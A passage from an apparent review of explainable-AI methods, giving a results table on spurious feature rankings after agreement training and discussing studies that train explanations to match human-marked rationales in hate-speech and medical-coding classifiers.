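| Bank Marketing, ordinary | 30.4 | 17.1 | 1.1 | 43.2 | 0.0 | 43.1 |
| Bank Marketing, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 25.1 | 12.0 | 0.1 | 34.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| California Housing, ordinary | 22.6 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| California Housing, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 21.2 | 20.4 | 1.4 | 25.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
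| Electricity, ordinary | 11.8 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Electricity, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 9.1 | 9.5 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

On Bank Marketing and Electricity, the figures fell or stayed at zero after training for agreement. On California Housing, five of the six methods did worse, and the figure for SHAP more than doubled, from 8.7 to 20.4 percent. The paper concludes that the training does not corrupt explanations. The results support this for the most extreme failure, since every figure is far below chance. The increase for SHAP is an exception, and it occurred on the same dataset where agreement rose to 96 and 79 percent.

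The test can detect explanations that confuse noise with real features, but not explanations that rank the real features in the wrong order. An explanation that places a random column in the top five might even be correct, if the network had learned to rely on that column by overfitting. The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether people make better decisions when explanations agree more.

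### Training explanations to match human judgement

Related methods train explanations to match the words that people have marked as the reasons for a label. These methods aim for *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, rather than agreement between two explanation methods. A plausible explanation can still be wrong about the model, for instance if it highlights an insult in a post that the model classified by its hashtag.

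In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned classifiers on posts in English and in a mixture of Hindi and English. For each harmful post, they added a penalty to the loss for the difference between the marked words and an explanation, which came from LIME, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input or attention. The penalty did not harm classification. On the English posts, the F1 score was 0.82 with ordinary training and between 0.82 and 0.84 with the penalty.

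Plausibility and erasure scores favoured different methods. On the mixed-language posts, LIME's top-ranked words overlapped most with the marked words, with an F1 score of 0.45, against 0.16 for gradient times input. But removing the top-ranked words lowered the model's confidence more for gradient times input (by 0.68) than for LIME (by 0.41). The families of methods still disagreed after training towards human reasons. Attention and gradient times input had a rank correlation of about 0.45 (Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the order of pairs), while LIME's correlations with the other methods were near zero or negative. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to LIME scoring whole words, while the other methods score word pieces. These figures describe models that had already received the extra training, so they do not show whether it raised or lowered agreement.

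In the medical-coding study, training attention weights on the marked evidence raised the plausibility of attention from 36.6 to 42.2, but raised that of gradient times input and Integrated Gradients by less than half a point. If the model had learned to rely on better evidence, these other explanations should have improved more. Edin and colleagues suggest that the training mainly corrected faults in attention as an explanation and did little to change the model's underlying logic. With the token-masking model, they reached 41.9 without marked evidence by multiplying attention by gradient times input.

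The benefits for task performance are uneven. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four small language models to focus their attention on marked words in six datasets. This sometimes improved classification of texts from a different domain, particularly for BERT, but the results varied with the task and the model. They also found that marked words that suffice for a model's prediction do not necessarily help it learn, because the surrounding words also affect the prediction.
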